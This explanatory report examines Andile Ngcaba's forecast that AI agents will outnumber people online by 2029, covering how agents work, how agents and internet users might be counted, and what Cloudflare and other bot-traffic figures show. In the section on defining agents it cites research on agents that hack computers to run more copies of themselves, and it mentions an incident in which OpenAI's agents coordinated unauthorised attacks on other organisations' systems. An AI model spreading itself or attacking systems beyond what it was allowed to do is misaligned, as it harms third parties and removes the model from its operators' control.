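# Andile Ngcaba's forecast that AI agents will outnumber humans online by 2029

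## What Andile Ngcaba forecast

Andile Ngcaba is a South African technology investor and a former head of the country's Department of Communications. In October 2026 ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported his forecast that AI agents would outnumber people on the internet within two to three years. He was speaking at Conext 2026, the annual event of Digital Council Africa, which he chairs. The council is an industry body for companies that build and run digital networks. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. An agent might compare fares and book a flight, while a simple chatbot would only explain how.

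Malinga (2026) covered the talk for ITWeb on 20 October in *AI agents to outnumber humans online by 2029*, but did not date the talk beyond calling it recent. No recording, slides or second report appears to be public. The available record of the forecast is a few sentences of quotation and paraphrase, so their exact wording matters more than usual.

### The wording

Malinga's article contains three claims about agents and people, which differ considerably in strength. The mildest is Malinga's own opening line, that agents "could outnumber humans operating on the internet" within two to three years. That would require only one more agent than there are people online.

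In his first quoted sentence, Ngcaba used "will" instead of "could" and gave a deadline, saying that "agents will supersede humans on the internet before 2030". But to supersede people is to take their place, which doesn't require outnumbering them. Agents might send most of the requests that websites receive while remaining fewer than people, or they might outnumber people and do very little. Ngcaba went on to talk about numbers, so he probably meant, at least in part, that agents would outnumber people.

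The next sentence goes much further. Within the same two to three years, Ngcaba said, the world's living population will amount to "a fraction of the number of agents" online. He is comparing agents with everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, while Malinga's version counted only the roughly six billion internet users. "A fraction of" also usually means a small part, which implies far more agents than people, although eight billion and one agents would be enough in strict arithmetic. There would have to be 80 billion agents for people to number a tenth as many, and 800 billion for people to number a hundredth as many. Seven billion agents in 2029 would therefore be enough to confirm Malinga's opening line but would contradict Ngcaba's own statement.

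Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, and "before 2030" extends that window by a couple of months at most. The "by 2029" in ITWeb's headline matches the window only if it means by the end of 2029. If it means by the start of 2029, it covers little more than the window's first few months.

Malinga's article contains no definition of an agent, estimate of how many exist today, growth rate or method, so readers can't use it to check the forecast. Ngcaba's conference talk may well have included figures that the short news story left out. In the words Malinga quotes, Ngcaba introduced the forecast with "There is a view that I strongly believe in", which presents it as an existing opinion he endorses rather than his own calculation. Malinga does not say who else holds this view or why.

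He also made two remarks that seem to conflict with this forecast. Directly after the "fraction" sentence, he said that the scale and speed of change make it "increasingly difficult to predict" the technology landscape of the coming years. Malinga also paraphrases him as saying that he finds even 2027 hard to forecast. These remarks are partly compatible with the forecast, since Ngcaba may be confident about the direction of one quantity while remaining unsure about the rest of the technology landscape.

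The number of agents depends on the details Ngcaba calls unpredictable. Software companies might settle on one long-running assistant for each person, or they might split every errand among fifty short-lived helpers, which would yield fifty times as many agents for the same amount of work. If nobody can foresee how the industry will build these systems next year, nobody can be very sure how many agents there will be the year after that, and the forecast could be too high or too low.

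Ngcaba had given a rough number of agents eleven months earlier, in late November 2025, at the annual ICT Summit in East London, South Africa. Nkhwashu (2025), in *SA's ICT sector urged to adapt to AI-driven future*, reported Ngcaba's prediction that trillions of agents would populate networks "in the coming years". Nkhwashu paraphrased the figure and did not quote Ngcaba giving it. Taken literally, "trillions" means at least two trillion, or about 250 agents for every person alive.

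Neither reporter attributes a forecast of "trillions of agents by 2029" to Ngcaba. The number comes from the East London talk and the date from the Conext talk. The earlier talk better explains what he expects agents to be. By Nkhwashu's account, he described software that schedules appointments, manages money and deals with companies' internal systems, and he told the audience, "They will do everything… you don't have to do it".

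He placed this in a history of communication that ran from the telegraph, through telephone networks that reserved a circuit for each call, to the internet. He expected that in the next stage, machines exchanging tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write, would replace human speech as the internet's dominant language. He also expected the change to strain existing arrangements for identity, tax, liability and labour. These predictions suggest that when he used the word "supersede" at Conext, he meant that agents would take over work and communication online as well as outnumber people.

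### Ngcaba and his interests

Ngcaba has spent most of his working life in communications. He was born in 1956, the son of a postmaster, and began as a bench technician at Philips in Johannesburg. He then joined the underground wing of the African National Congress (ANC), which trained him in military communications in Angola and the Soviet Union. He returned from exile in 1990 and ran information technology at the ANC's headquarters. After South Africa's first democratic election, in 1994, he became director-general of the Department of Communications, its most senior official, and stayed until December 2003. The department drafted more than ten pieces of legislation in those years, including the bill that became the Electronic Communications Act.

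In business he chaired Dimension Data's Middle East and Africa arm and helped create Seacom, the first undersea fibre-optic cable to serve Africa's east coast. An undated biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a master's degree in commerce with a major in information systems, an honorary doctorate, an adjunct professorship in computer science at Nelson Mandela University, and a seat on the South African presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution". His decades of inside experience in networks and telecoms policy are a good background for judging whether infrastructure will get built, but they give him no special access to the number of agents running on other companies' computers.

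His two investment firms cover different parts of the field. One of them, Convergence Partners, invests in digital infrastructure. *Convergence Partners eyes key infrastructure investments* (Malinga, 2025) and a speaker biography from Datacentrix, one of the firm's holdings, date its founding to 2003, but the ITU biography gives 2006. The portfolio includes Datacentrix, which integrates computer systems for businesses, the broadband company CSquared, the fleet-tracking company Ctrack, and inq., which provides computing close to where customers use it. Convergence raised $296 million for its third fund, according to BusinessLIVE's *Convergence Partners Investments rebranded to Solcon Capital* (2023).

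Solcon Capital, which split off from the group in 2023, is the AI investor. TechCentral, another South African technology news site, reported at the time that Solcon would back generative AI, large language models, cybersecurity and quantum computing in South Africa, India and Southeast Asia. Solcon also planned an investment platform with its own language model. TechCentral's *Ngcaba’s Solcon Capital, IFC pursue ‘deep tech’ opportunity* (2024) reports that Solcon partnered that year with the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, to fund companies in AI and related fields.

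A month after the Conext article, Ngcaba proposed a R100 million AI fund to President Cyril Ramaphosa and offered to supply a quarter of it. ITWeb's *Ngcaba puts R25m on the table for SA’s R100m AI fund* (2026) reports that he made the offer at a working lunch in Silicon Valley. He challenged development finance institutions to put in the rest. The money would buy start-ups access to computing power, a cost that he said "burns cash quickly".

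Digital Council Africa, which hosted the talk, has a stake in the same growth. Its members include fibre and mobile operators, tower companies, data centre and cloud providers, and submarine cable operators, according to its *ICASA’s DRAFT RAPID DEPLYMENT REGULATIONS 2026* (2026). The group began in 2010 as a fibre industry body, and TechCentral's *Ngcaba takes helm at fibre council* (2017) reports that its executive committee unanimously elected Ngcaba to lead it. He kept the post when the group took its present name, according to TechCentral's *FTTx Council Africa rebrands as the Digital Council* (2020). Malinga calls him its chairman and a regulatory submission by the group lists him as president, though both titles seem to refer to the same job.

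Ngcaba invests in networks, data centres and AI companies, all of which agents will need if they multiply as he expects. This interest is worth disclosing, but it doesn't count against the forecast, because an investor who sincerely expected billions of agents would buy much the same assets. He had also taken up AI well before this talk. *Without AI sovereignty, Africa risks digital colonisation* (Malinga, 2025) reported that he spoke about African control over AI and data at the previous Conext, in October 2025.

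### How an agent works

Scheduling an appointment, one of Ngcaba's own examples, shows how an agent works. A person types a goal, such as "book a dentist for Thursday afternoon". Ordinary software passes the goal to an AI model, along with a list of tools the model may use, such as a calendar and a web browser. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it writes a request, known as a tool call, in a format the software recognises. The software carries out the request and returns the result, in this case that the person is free after three o'clock.

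The model now takes the goal, its earlier request and the result as input and writes its next request, for the dentist's open slots. If the only free slot is at two, it may try another dentist or check with the person whether the earlier meeting can move. This loop of tool calls and results continues until the model marks the job as finished, reaches a limit set by the developer, or returns the task to the person.

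Engineers have begun to call the surrounding software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the part of the system through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, tracks its progress, resumes work and produces effects outside itself. The division between model and harness matters for counting agents because a company can connect a single model to a million loops, each with its own goal and record of progress. Starting another agent is more like opening a browser tab than hiring an employee, and an agent with the right tool can start more agents without human approval.

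The simplest chatbots receive a message, write a reply and wait for the next message. Many chatbots now go through a short loop, searching the web or running code before they answer, so the boundary between chatbots and agents has blurred.

Agents also differ from most bots. A bot is any automated program that makes requests online, and bots are far older than AI agents. One might check the price of a television every hour and send an alert when it falls. Another kind, the crawler, fetches web pages in bulk for a search engine's index or for training AI models. Such programs usually follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, so the price checker may stop working if the shop redesigns its page. An agent chooses its next action based on the last result, so it has some chance of finding the price in its new place. Agents that make requests online count as bots, but they are a minority,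 so a large number of bots is not by itself evidence of a large number of agents.

Running all this takes computing power, and the amount depends largely on how many tokens the model has to read and write. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, which a language model typically does one token at a time. Agents tend to need far more inference than chatbots because at each step the model reads the record of the job so far.

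Suppose an errand takes twenty steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000, although the final record is only 20,000 tokens long. Developers reduce this computation by storing intermediate results so the chips don't have to repeat it. Even so, an agent in the middle of a job occupies far more hardware than an idle one, which needs almost none.

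### The velocity stack

Ngcaba divided the AI industry into three layers, which he called the "velocity stack". Compute is at the bottom, models and agents are in the middle, and governance and science are at the top.

The bottom layer consists of what Ngcaba and others in the industry call AI factories, data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that carry out most AI training and inference. According to Malinga, Ngcaba saw a shift in who supplies this computing. The very large general-purpose cloud companies remain in the market, but specialised firms now rent out high-end GPUs directly or sell inference as a service, where the customer pays for a model's output and never deals with the chips. A business can therefore use agents without owning any hardware.

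In the middle layer, Ngcaba singled out the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents connect to tools, data and services. One advantage of a common standard is that it reduces the work of connecting them. If the makers of ten agent products each wrote a separate connector for each of a hundred services, they would need a thousand connectors. With a shared protocol, each product and each service implements its own side once, for a total of 110 implementations. Ngcaba observed that few people used to know about MCP and that there are now marketplaces and "large numbers of MCPs". He presumably meant the connectors, since the protocol is a single standard. The connectors are a sign that agents have more to do, but they are not agents themselves, and one connector may serve many agents or none.

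He gave less detail about the top layer, at least in Malinga's account. He mentioned virtual cell models, which are AI simulations that might help researchers discover treatments and shorten drug trials. He also argued for adaptable governance frameworks over early legislation and raised concerns about the weaponisation of AI.

The "velocity" in the name refers to the pace of change. Ngcaba said businesses once planned around product launches months or years apart, whereas AI now changes over days and weeks. The stack is the closest the talk comes to a reason for the forecast. More chips allow more inference, cheap rental makes that inference available to more businesses, and a common protocol lets their agents operate in more places. Each link is plausible, but none comes with a rate, and faster improvement in models doesn't necessarily mean faster growth in the number of agents. A better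 model might lead people to delegate many more tasks, but it might also let one agent do a job that used to take ten.

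## What counts as an agent and as a human online

Ngcaba's forecast compares two quantities, which makes it an inequality:

A(t) > H(t)

A(t) is the number of AI agents online on date t, and H(t) is the number of humans. Malinga's opening line comes true if A(t) > H(t) by the end of 2029. Ngcaba's stronger sentence about the living population requires A(t) > k × H(t), where k might be 10 or 100.

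Neither H(t) nor A(t) has a fixed definition yet. H(t) could be anything from under two billion to more than eight billion, depending on whether it counts the people online at a given moment or everyone alive. A(t) varies far more, because the same software doing the same work can count as one agent, as twenty-one, or as a small fraction of one. Anyone who chose the units afterwards could therefore declare the forecast right or wrong.

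### Three counts of people

The largest human total is the world population, which Chamie (2026), in *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion*, puts at 8.3 billion. Chamie is a former director of the UN Population Division, whose 2024 projections are still the current official edition. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the UN projection for 1 July 2026 as 8,300,678,395, though population counts are not that precise. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. The difference of 100 million would matter only if the numbers of agents and people were nearly equal. With growth of about 0.8% a year, the total will be roughly 8.5 billion in 2029.

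Two weeks after Malinga's article, ITU (2026) published a new estimate of 6.3 billion internet users, or 76% of the world's population. It also revised its 2025 figure from 6 billion to 6.1 billion, so even the count of humans online can change by 100 million after it is published. If the number keeps rising by about 200 million a year, it will reach 6.9 billion in 2029. Most of the room for growth is in poorer countries, since 93% of people in high-income countries are already online, compared with 32% in low-income ones.

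The ITU defines an internet user broadly, as anyone who has gone online from any location, on any type of device, in the last three months (Our World in Data, 2026). Someone who borrowed a phone for one afternoon in that time counts as much as someone who is online all day.

The smallest total is the number of people online at one moment. There is no direct count, but multiplying internet users by the share of the day they spend online gives an estimate. Intelpoint's *On average, an individual spends 6 hours and 38 minutes* puts that share at 27.6%:

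6.3 billion × 6.63 hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 1.7 billion people

This is an average over the day, and it is probably too high. A similar figure from the reference site DataReportal, six hours and forty minutes, covered only users aged 16 to 64, according to an undated article in Fortune. The ITU's 6.3 billion also includes children, pensioners and people who rarely go online. Even within the surveyed group, DataReportal's *Digital 2025* describes users aged 55 to 64 as considerably less active online than younger people.

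The time people spend on social media and short videos gives a rough lower estimate of how many are online at once. The Turkish newspaper Güneş, in *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026), gives a world average of 19 hours and 18 minutes a week from the Digital 2027 report. That is about two and three-quarter hours a day, or about 700 million people online at once on this measure. People also work, shop and read online, so the true number is likely to be well above that. The calculation below uses 1.7 billion, which sets the threshold for agents slightly too high.

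### Five counts of agents

A count of agent products would include each assistant, coding tool or customer-service system once, however many customers it has. That number will always be far below the number of people, so Ngcaba can't have meant this kind of count.

Deployed agents are those that someone has set up and is using, whether or not they are running at a given moment. If a million customers each connect the same assistant to their own calendar and email, that product counts as a million deployed agents.

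Registered accounts are the logins, keys or profiles that online services issue to agents. They are easy to count because each service keeps a list. But an account can remain after its agent stops running, and one agent may have accounts with a dozen services.

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent. The number of instances started per day measures events and can be very large. An assistant that starts up fifty times adds fifty to this count, while a woman who picks up her phone fifty times is still one internet user.

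Concurrent agents are the instances running at the same moment. Their number depends on how many agents people have deployed, the share of the day each one runs (its duty cycle), and how many copies of each run at once. Web traffic statistics count requests, which measure how busy agents are rather than how many exist.

### One errand under each count

Suppose a man in Durban asks his assistant to find a family holiday. The assistant works for ten minutes. Early on, it starts 20 sub-agents that run at the same time. Each checks one hotel or airline for two minutes and then stops.

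| Unit | Count for this errand |
|---|---|
| Agent products | 1, shared with every other customer |
| Deployed agents | 1 |
| Registered accounts | 0 if they all use the man's own logins, 1 if the sub-agents share the assistant's account, 21 if each has its own |
| Instances started that day | 21 |
| Concurrent agents at the busiest moment | 21 |
| Concurrent agents, averaged over the day | 0.035 |

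The last figure, the daily average, comes from adding up running time. The assistant ran for ten minutes and the sub-agents for forty in total, which makes 50 agent-minutes. Dividing by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives an average of about 0.035 agents. The largest count in the table is about 600 times that, although both figures describe the same man and the same holiday.

If all 6.3 billion internet users handed over one such errand a day, Ngcaba's forecast could be right by a huge margin, level, or badly wrong, depending on how agents and humans are counted. The users' assistants would create 132 billion new instances daily, about sixteen for every person alive. There would be 6.3 billion deployed agents, one for each internet user. But only about 220 million agents would be running at an average moment, an eighth of the number of people online then.

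If the developer rewrote the assistant to check the hotels and airlines itself, one after another, the world total would fall from 132 billion instances a day to 6.3 billion, though every family would get the same holiday. The average number of concurrent agents would hardly change, because the total running time would stay close to 50 minutes. That makes it a more stable measure than the number of instances, although faster chips would still lower the average by finishing each errand sooner.

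### Where one agent ends and another begins

Much of the difference depends on whether the 20 sub-agents count separately. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), of Harvard University and NTT Research, offer a rule for this in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They study the danger that agents pursuing unintended goals might break into computers and use them to run more agents, which would make them better at breaking into computers. They model whether such a population grows or dies out, so they had to define its size.

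Under one definition, an AI population is a set of active AI systems. Each system, or "unit", consists of a model with its tools, memory and computing budget. N(t) is the number of units at time t, not the number of machines, processes or API calls (single requests from one program to another). A controller and its internal sub-agents count as one unit when they act as one system.

Under this rule, the holiday errand counts as one unit that exists for ten minutes. If all internet users ran that errand daily, the average number of concurrent agents would be about 44 million rather than 220 million. The rule also excludes idle assistants and accounts with nothing running behind them. Restarting an agent, moving it to another server or copying its model adds to the count only if it results in an additional active system. These exclusions suit a model that tracks losses as well as additions,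 since a list that only grows would hide a decline. Losses include agents that exhaust their computing budget or that someone detects and shuts down.

Taken literally, though, the definition would leave out most of the agents Ngcaba was talking about. Crawley and Tanaka require a new unit to be able to help add further units, which an assistant that can only book dentist appointments cannot do. The condition makes sense for studying agents that spread by hacking, but it is irrelevant to whether agents outnumber people, so a general count can drop it and keep the rest of the definition.

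The phrase "act as one system" also leaves some cases unclear. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 concurrent agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. The rule might count them as one agent if one controller directed them all, but it would count all 10,000 if they worked more like separate researchers who shared their notes.

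Communication alone doesn't seem to merge agents into a single unit. Crawley and Tanaka also discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a message board to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. They cite it as an example of a population growing by recruiting agents that were already running, which implies that the recruits still counted as separate agents.

Agents can also be counted by the role they play for a user. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, tries to estimate the number of AI systems with traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, that might make them candidates for moral consideration. This category is narrower than agents, but its members are also hard to count, because operators can clone them or move them between machines, and one cluster of chips might provide conversation for a hundred virtual friends.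 Shiller counts the interfaces that users see, so each of those friends counts separately.

Shiller's rule also counts the holiday assistant as one agent, since the man deals with only one assistant. But the assistant keeps its role in his life overnight, when it is idle, so Shiller's approach comes close to counting deployed agents. Crawley and Tanaka's approach comes close to counting concurrent agents, without counting sub-agents separately.

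Counting deployed agents can also understate how many are in use. Suppose a bank sets up one customer-service agent, and 10,000 customers are talking to it at lunchtime. The bank would count one deployed agent, but the customers are using 10,000 running instances, each with its own goal and its own record of the conversation. A world in which a few large companies serve everyone might therefore have few deployed agents and very many concurrent ones.

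### What registrations can hide

Registration counts are easy to use because they are ready-made, but they can mean little. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the cloud security company's researchers got into the site's misconfigured database and found only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Fortune (2026) reported that the site's own count passed 1.6 million within days.

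The ratio could be real, since an enthusiast might run 88 agents, or a few people might run thousands each. But Wiz found that the site did not limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have added millions of agents with a simple loop. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Some of the 1.5 million may therefore never have been agents, and the total does not show how many.

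Registered agents thus already outnumbered their human owners on Moltbook by 88 to 1. At that ratio, about 72 million owners, little more than 1% of internet users, would be enough to push the world's registered agents past 6.3 billion, even if most of those agents did nothing.

### Matching agents with people

A fair comparison treats inactive people and inactive agents the same way. The ITU counts anyone who went online in the last three months, even if they are offline now. The number of deployed agents is the natural match because it also includes idle ones. Applying the same three-month window to agents would exclude those that people set up once and abandoned.

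The number of agents running at one moment is best compared with the number of people online at that moment, since both counts exclude the inactive. Comparing running agents with all internet users would include people who are asleep but exclude idle agents, which would make the forecast look worse than it is. The forecast would look better than it is if all deployed agents were compared with only the people online at one moment.

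The two fair comparisons can still disagree, because agents and people may be active for different shares of the day. Concurrent agents outnumber people online when:

deployed agents × duty cycle × copies running at once > internet users × 0.276

An agent that runs one copy at a time for 1% of the day is active for about 14 minutes. At that rate, the agents running at an average moment would outnumber the people online only if there were 28 agents for every internet user, or some 174 billion in all. If agents ran around the clock, 1.7 billion would be enough, even though internet users would still outnumber them by more than three to one.

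The world's population is a less natural number to compare with agents, because two billion people are not on the internet, but Ngcaba's wording requires that comparison too. The number of deployed agents is again the closest match. Registered agents would have to be compared with human accounts on the same services, and instances started per day with the number of times people go online, but neither is what people usually mean by the number of humans.

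| Agents | People | People in 2026 | People in 2029, if trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed agents that ran in the last three months | Internet users | 6.3 billion | about 6.9 billion |
| Deployed agents that ran in the last three months | Everyone alive | 8.3 billion | about 8.5 billion |
| Concurrent agents, averaged over the day | People online at one moment, averaged over the day | up to about 1.7 billion | up to about 1.9 billion |

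### A wording to judge in 2029

A testable version of the forecast also needs a minimum standard for what counts as an agent. Counting every chatbot that runs a short search before it answers would add a great many agents to the total. Requiring at least two tool calls, with the model choosing one based on the result of another, excludes chatbots that only write replies and scripts that follow fixed steps. It still includes a chatbot that searches, reads the results and searches again. Some people will find that too lenient, and a threshold of ten calls would be just as easy to specify, as long as everyone agrees on it before the results are in.

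With that settled, the forecast could read:

> The number of AI agents that run at least once and use the public internet between 1 October and 31 December 2029 will exceed the ITU's estimate of internet users for 2029. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by making at least two tool calls, choosing at least one of them based on an earlier result. Each deployed agent counts once, however often it runs and however many people it serves. Sub-agents count as part of the agent that started them, and registrations alone do not count.

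The version for a single moment would use the same definition of an agent but count each running copy:

> Averaged over the same three months, the number of agents running at once will exceed the number of people online at once. Each conversation with an agent counts as one agent, but sub-agents count as part of the agent that started them.

Ngcaba's stronger claim compares agents with everyone alive instead of only internet users. If "a fraction" means a tenth or less, it would require at least ten deployed agents per person, or about 85 billion. The ITU can supply the number of internet users, but the number of agents would probably have to be estimated from the records of the companies that run them. If the plausible range for agents included the human total, the result would be inconclusive.

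## What web traffic shows

There is no public register of the world's AI agents, but several companies publish figures on how much web traffic comes from software. In June 2026, Cloudflare reported that bots were making more web requests than people. That figure covers requests from bots of every kind, not the number of AI agents, so it doesn't show that Ngcaba's forecast has already come true.

### How a network company sorts requests

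Opening a web page sends an HTTP request, a message asking a web server for a page or file. Many websites route these requests through Cloudflare, which stores copies of their pages close to visitors and blocks attacks. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report from July 2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that the company's network handles more than a fifth of the web.

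*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes, layer by layer, the clues each request carries about its sender. One is the User-Agent, a line of text that names the browser or program and its version. Google's crawler uses the name Googlebot, but any program can copy the line an ordinary browser would send. The internet address suggests whether the request comes from a data centre or a home connection. When the two computers set up encryption, the visitor's software lists the methods it supports, and that list often identifies the software. If the visitor runs a full browser, code in the page can also read the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores.

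Cloudflare uses clues like these to classify requests as bot or likely human. It also keeps a list of "verified" bots, such as search engine crawlers, which it approves by hand, according to *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, a page on its public statistics site, Cloudflare Radar.

A change in how Cloudflare classifies requests can look like a change in traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which tracks Cloudflare's figures, gives two likely cases. In June 2026, a program that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude assistant jumped from under 3.11% to 10.78% of verified bot requests, probably because Cloudflare had just begun to recognise it as Anthropic's. Then, on 24 September, the worldwide bot share rose by about two percentage points overnight, with same-day jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Bot activity is unlikely to have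 changed in three distant countries on the same date, so a new classification rule is the better explanation.

Cloudflare can't see requests to websites on other networks or tell who a bot is working for. By TechnologyChecker's count, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore in June but only 11.8% of those from Mexico. PPC Land (2026) points out that the regions with high figures, such as Hesse in Germany, have far more data centres than expected for their populations. An agent working for someone in Mexico City may well run in one of those data centres, and its requests would then count as traffic from that region.

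### More bots than people, on one measure

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's co-founder and chief executive, posted that bots had passed human traffic online for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gives the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans.

Those percentages cover only requests for HTML, the document that holds a page's text and layout. Bots made only 34.8% of all requests in June, according to TechnologyChecker. The latest readings, from 1 October, are 35.5% for the third quarter and a provisional 36.2% for September, so people's browsers still send nearly two-thirds of the requests Cloudflare handles.

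The gap arises because a person's browser requests a web page's HTML and then each photo, font and script separately, while a simple crawler often requests only the HTML. The two June figures are consistent if people's browsers send about two and a half times as many requests per HTML page as bots do. The HTML share is closer to a measure of pages opened, but neither figure measures the number of visitors.

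Bots had probably overtaken people in HTML requests before June. Non-AI bots already made half of all HTML requests in 2025, more than people did, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025). *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026), a Cloudflare Radar report on the first quarter of 2026, also put the non-human share of HTML requests above 50%. Prince conceded that the crossover date was unclear because the data was "a bit messy".

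### Prince's forecasts

Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, reports that Prince predicted at the Web Summit conference in November 2025 that the crossover would come in the second half of 2027. In March 2026, at South by Southwest, he moved his forecast to the first half of 2027. In May his staff told him that it had already happened, at least 13 months before the start of the period he first predicted.

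Prince runs one of the world's largest networks and had access to its data, yet he still expected the change too late, which is a reason not to dismiss Ngcaba's forecast. Differences in measurement may explain part of Prince's error. In March, Weiss published the figure of more than 50% while Prince was still predicting 2027, so people at Cloudflare were apparently using different definitions or different data.

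Prince now expects bots to send about 1,000 times as much traffic as people in five years (around 2031). He added the "giant caveat" that all his earlier predictions on the subject had been wrong. Thomas Seifert, Cloudflare's finance chief, had mentioned the same multiple on an August earnings call, where the company suggested that humans could become a "rounding error", according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026).

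Bots currently request 1.35 HTML pages for every one that people request. That ratio would have to nearly quadruple every year to reach the 1,000 that Prince forecasts for 2031. TechnologyChecker's quarterly figures, which cover all requests, show much slower growth. Bots sent 0.43 requests for each human request in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.55 a year later, a rise of 28%. Five more years at that rate would bring the ratio to just under two. Prince's forecast therefore depends on some small, fast-growing kind of bot coming to account for most traffic, and AI agents are the obvious candidate.

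### Why Thales reports a different share

Thales, the French technology group that owns the security company Imperva, publishes an annual *Bad Bot Report*. According to Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, Thales found that automated traffic made up 51% of web traffic in 2024 and more than 53% in 2025. By that measure, bot traffic overtook human traffic by 2024 at the latest.

The Thales figures are not comparable to Cloudflare's 57.5%, despite being close to it. Chowdhury explains that Imperva counts all requests to its customers, including API calls. The comparable Cloudflare figure is therefore the share of all requests, which was about 30% in 2025.

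| Source | What it counts | Period | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | HTML pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests | July–September 2025 | 30.1% |
| Cloudflare | All requests | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Thales | All requests, including API calls | 2024 | 51% |
| Thales | All requests, including API calls | 2025 | above 53% |

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the companies' customers. TechnologyChecker notes that Imperva defends login pages, checkouts and APIs, where automated abuse concentrates. Imperva is therefore likely to record a larger share of bots than Cloudflare, whose customers include many ordinary websites, some of them on free plans.

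Cloudflare and Thales sell protection against bots, as does HUMAN Security, whose figures on agents appear below. Cloudflare also wants AI companies to pay for crawling, according to *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (Brady, 2026). A high bot share helps to sell both the protection and the paid crawling.

Flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that Prince presented an HTML-only number as a fact about the whole internet, while his own dashboard showed about two-thirds of traffic coming from people. The complaint about scope is fair, but the charge of lying is much harder to support, since Prince cited a public dashboard on which anyone can switch to the other figure. Commercial interest explains the choice of headline number better than it explains the number itself.

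### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Prince attributed the crossover to fast-growing agentic traffic, meaning requests that AI agents make while carrying out tasks. Some coverage went further and treated all bot traffic as agent traffic. Tom's Hardware, for example, reported that Cloudflare was charting agents that browse on people's behalf, rather than older crawlers and search indexers.

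Cloudflare's own breakdown doesn't support that. In the first quarter of 2026, search engine crawlers made up 31.1% of verified bot traffic, AI crawlers 21.8%, and tools for search ranking and analytics 13.3%, according to Weiss. AI agents that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks made up 0.16%.

Crawling for AI training is far larger. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52% of June 2026 requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. Rijo gives a similar number, 50.6%, but as a share of all traffic. That can't be right, because if you add the 10.7% he gives for search bots, the total exceeds the 57.4% he gives for all bots.

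According to HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, traffic from agents that take actions, such as clicking links and filling in forms, grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its previous level (cited in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Scraper traffic grew by 597% over the same period. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, although their share was shrinking.

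Growth of that size is possible only from a very small base. In Weiss's figures, agents send 16 of every 10,000 verified bot requests. If agent requests grew 80-fold while all others stayed level, agents would send about 1,280 requests compared with 9,984 from other bots, which is still a small minority. A second year of the same growth would take agents past 100,000 requests, about ten times the rest combined. The outcome depends on whether growth continues near that pace once the base is larger, and one year of data can't settle that.

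A rough ceiling on agentic traffic comes from combining two of these sources. AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, according to TechRadar. If training crawlers were 67.5% of that, as in HUMAN's data, agents and every other kind of AI bot shared the remaining 32.5%:

4.2% × 32.5% ≈ 1.4% of HTML requests

The two companies have different customers, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It still helps assess one reading of Ngcaba's forecast, that agents will "supersede" people by sending most of the web's requests. Starting from 1.4%, agents would have to send about 70 times as many requests to reach half of the total, if all other traffic stayed level. HUMAN recorded slightly more growth than that in a single year, so an agent majority isn't an absurd idea, but agents are nowhere near one now.

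The definition of an agent also affects the traffic figures. Claude's page fetcher, which runs when a user asks for something, made 5.72% of verified bot requests in September, according to TechnologyChecker. That is about 36 times Weiss's figure for all AI agents six months earlier. Some of those fetches answer a single question and others may be part of a long job with many tool calls, but the requests look the same.

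### From pages to agents

Even a perfect measure of agentic traffic would not give the number of agents, because an agent can open far more pages than a person. Suppose each person opens 5 pages a day and each agent, comparing products or gathering research, opens 5,000. If people outnumbered agents 1,000 to one, agents would still produce half of the traffic.

The general rule is:

agents ÷ people = (agents' requests ÷ people's requests) × (pages per person ÷ pages per agent)

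With people still opening 5 pages each, the result depends heavily on the last term:

| Pages each agent opens | Agents per 1,000 people if agents send half the traffic | Agents per 1,000 people if agents send 1,000 times as much as people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The last column uses Prince's forecast for 2031 and generously assumes that every bot by then is an agent. The same traffic could come from exactly one agent per person, if each agent opened 5,000 pages, or from a thousand agents per person, if each opened only 5. In the first case, agents would only equal humans in number two years after Ngcaba's deadline, while in the second, his forecast would have been far too cautious.

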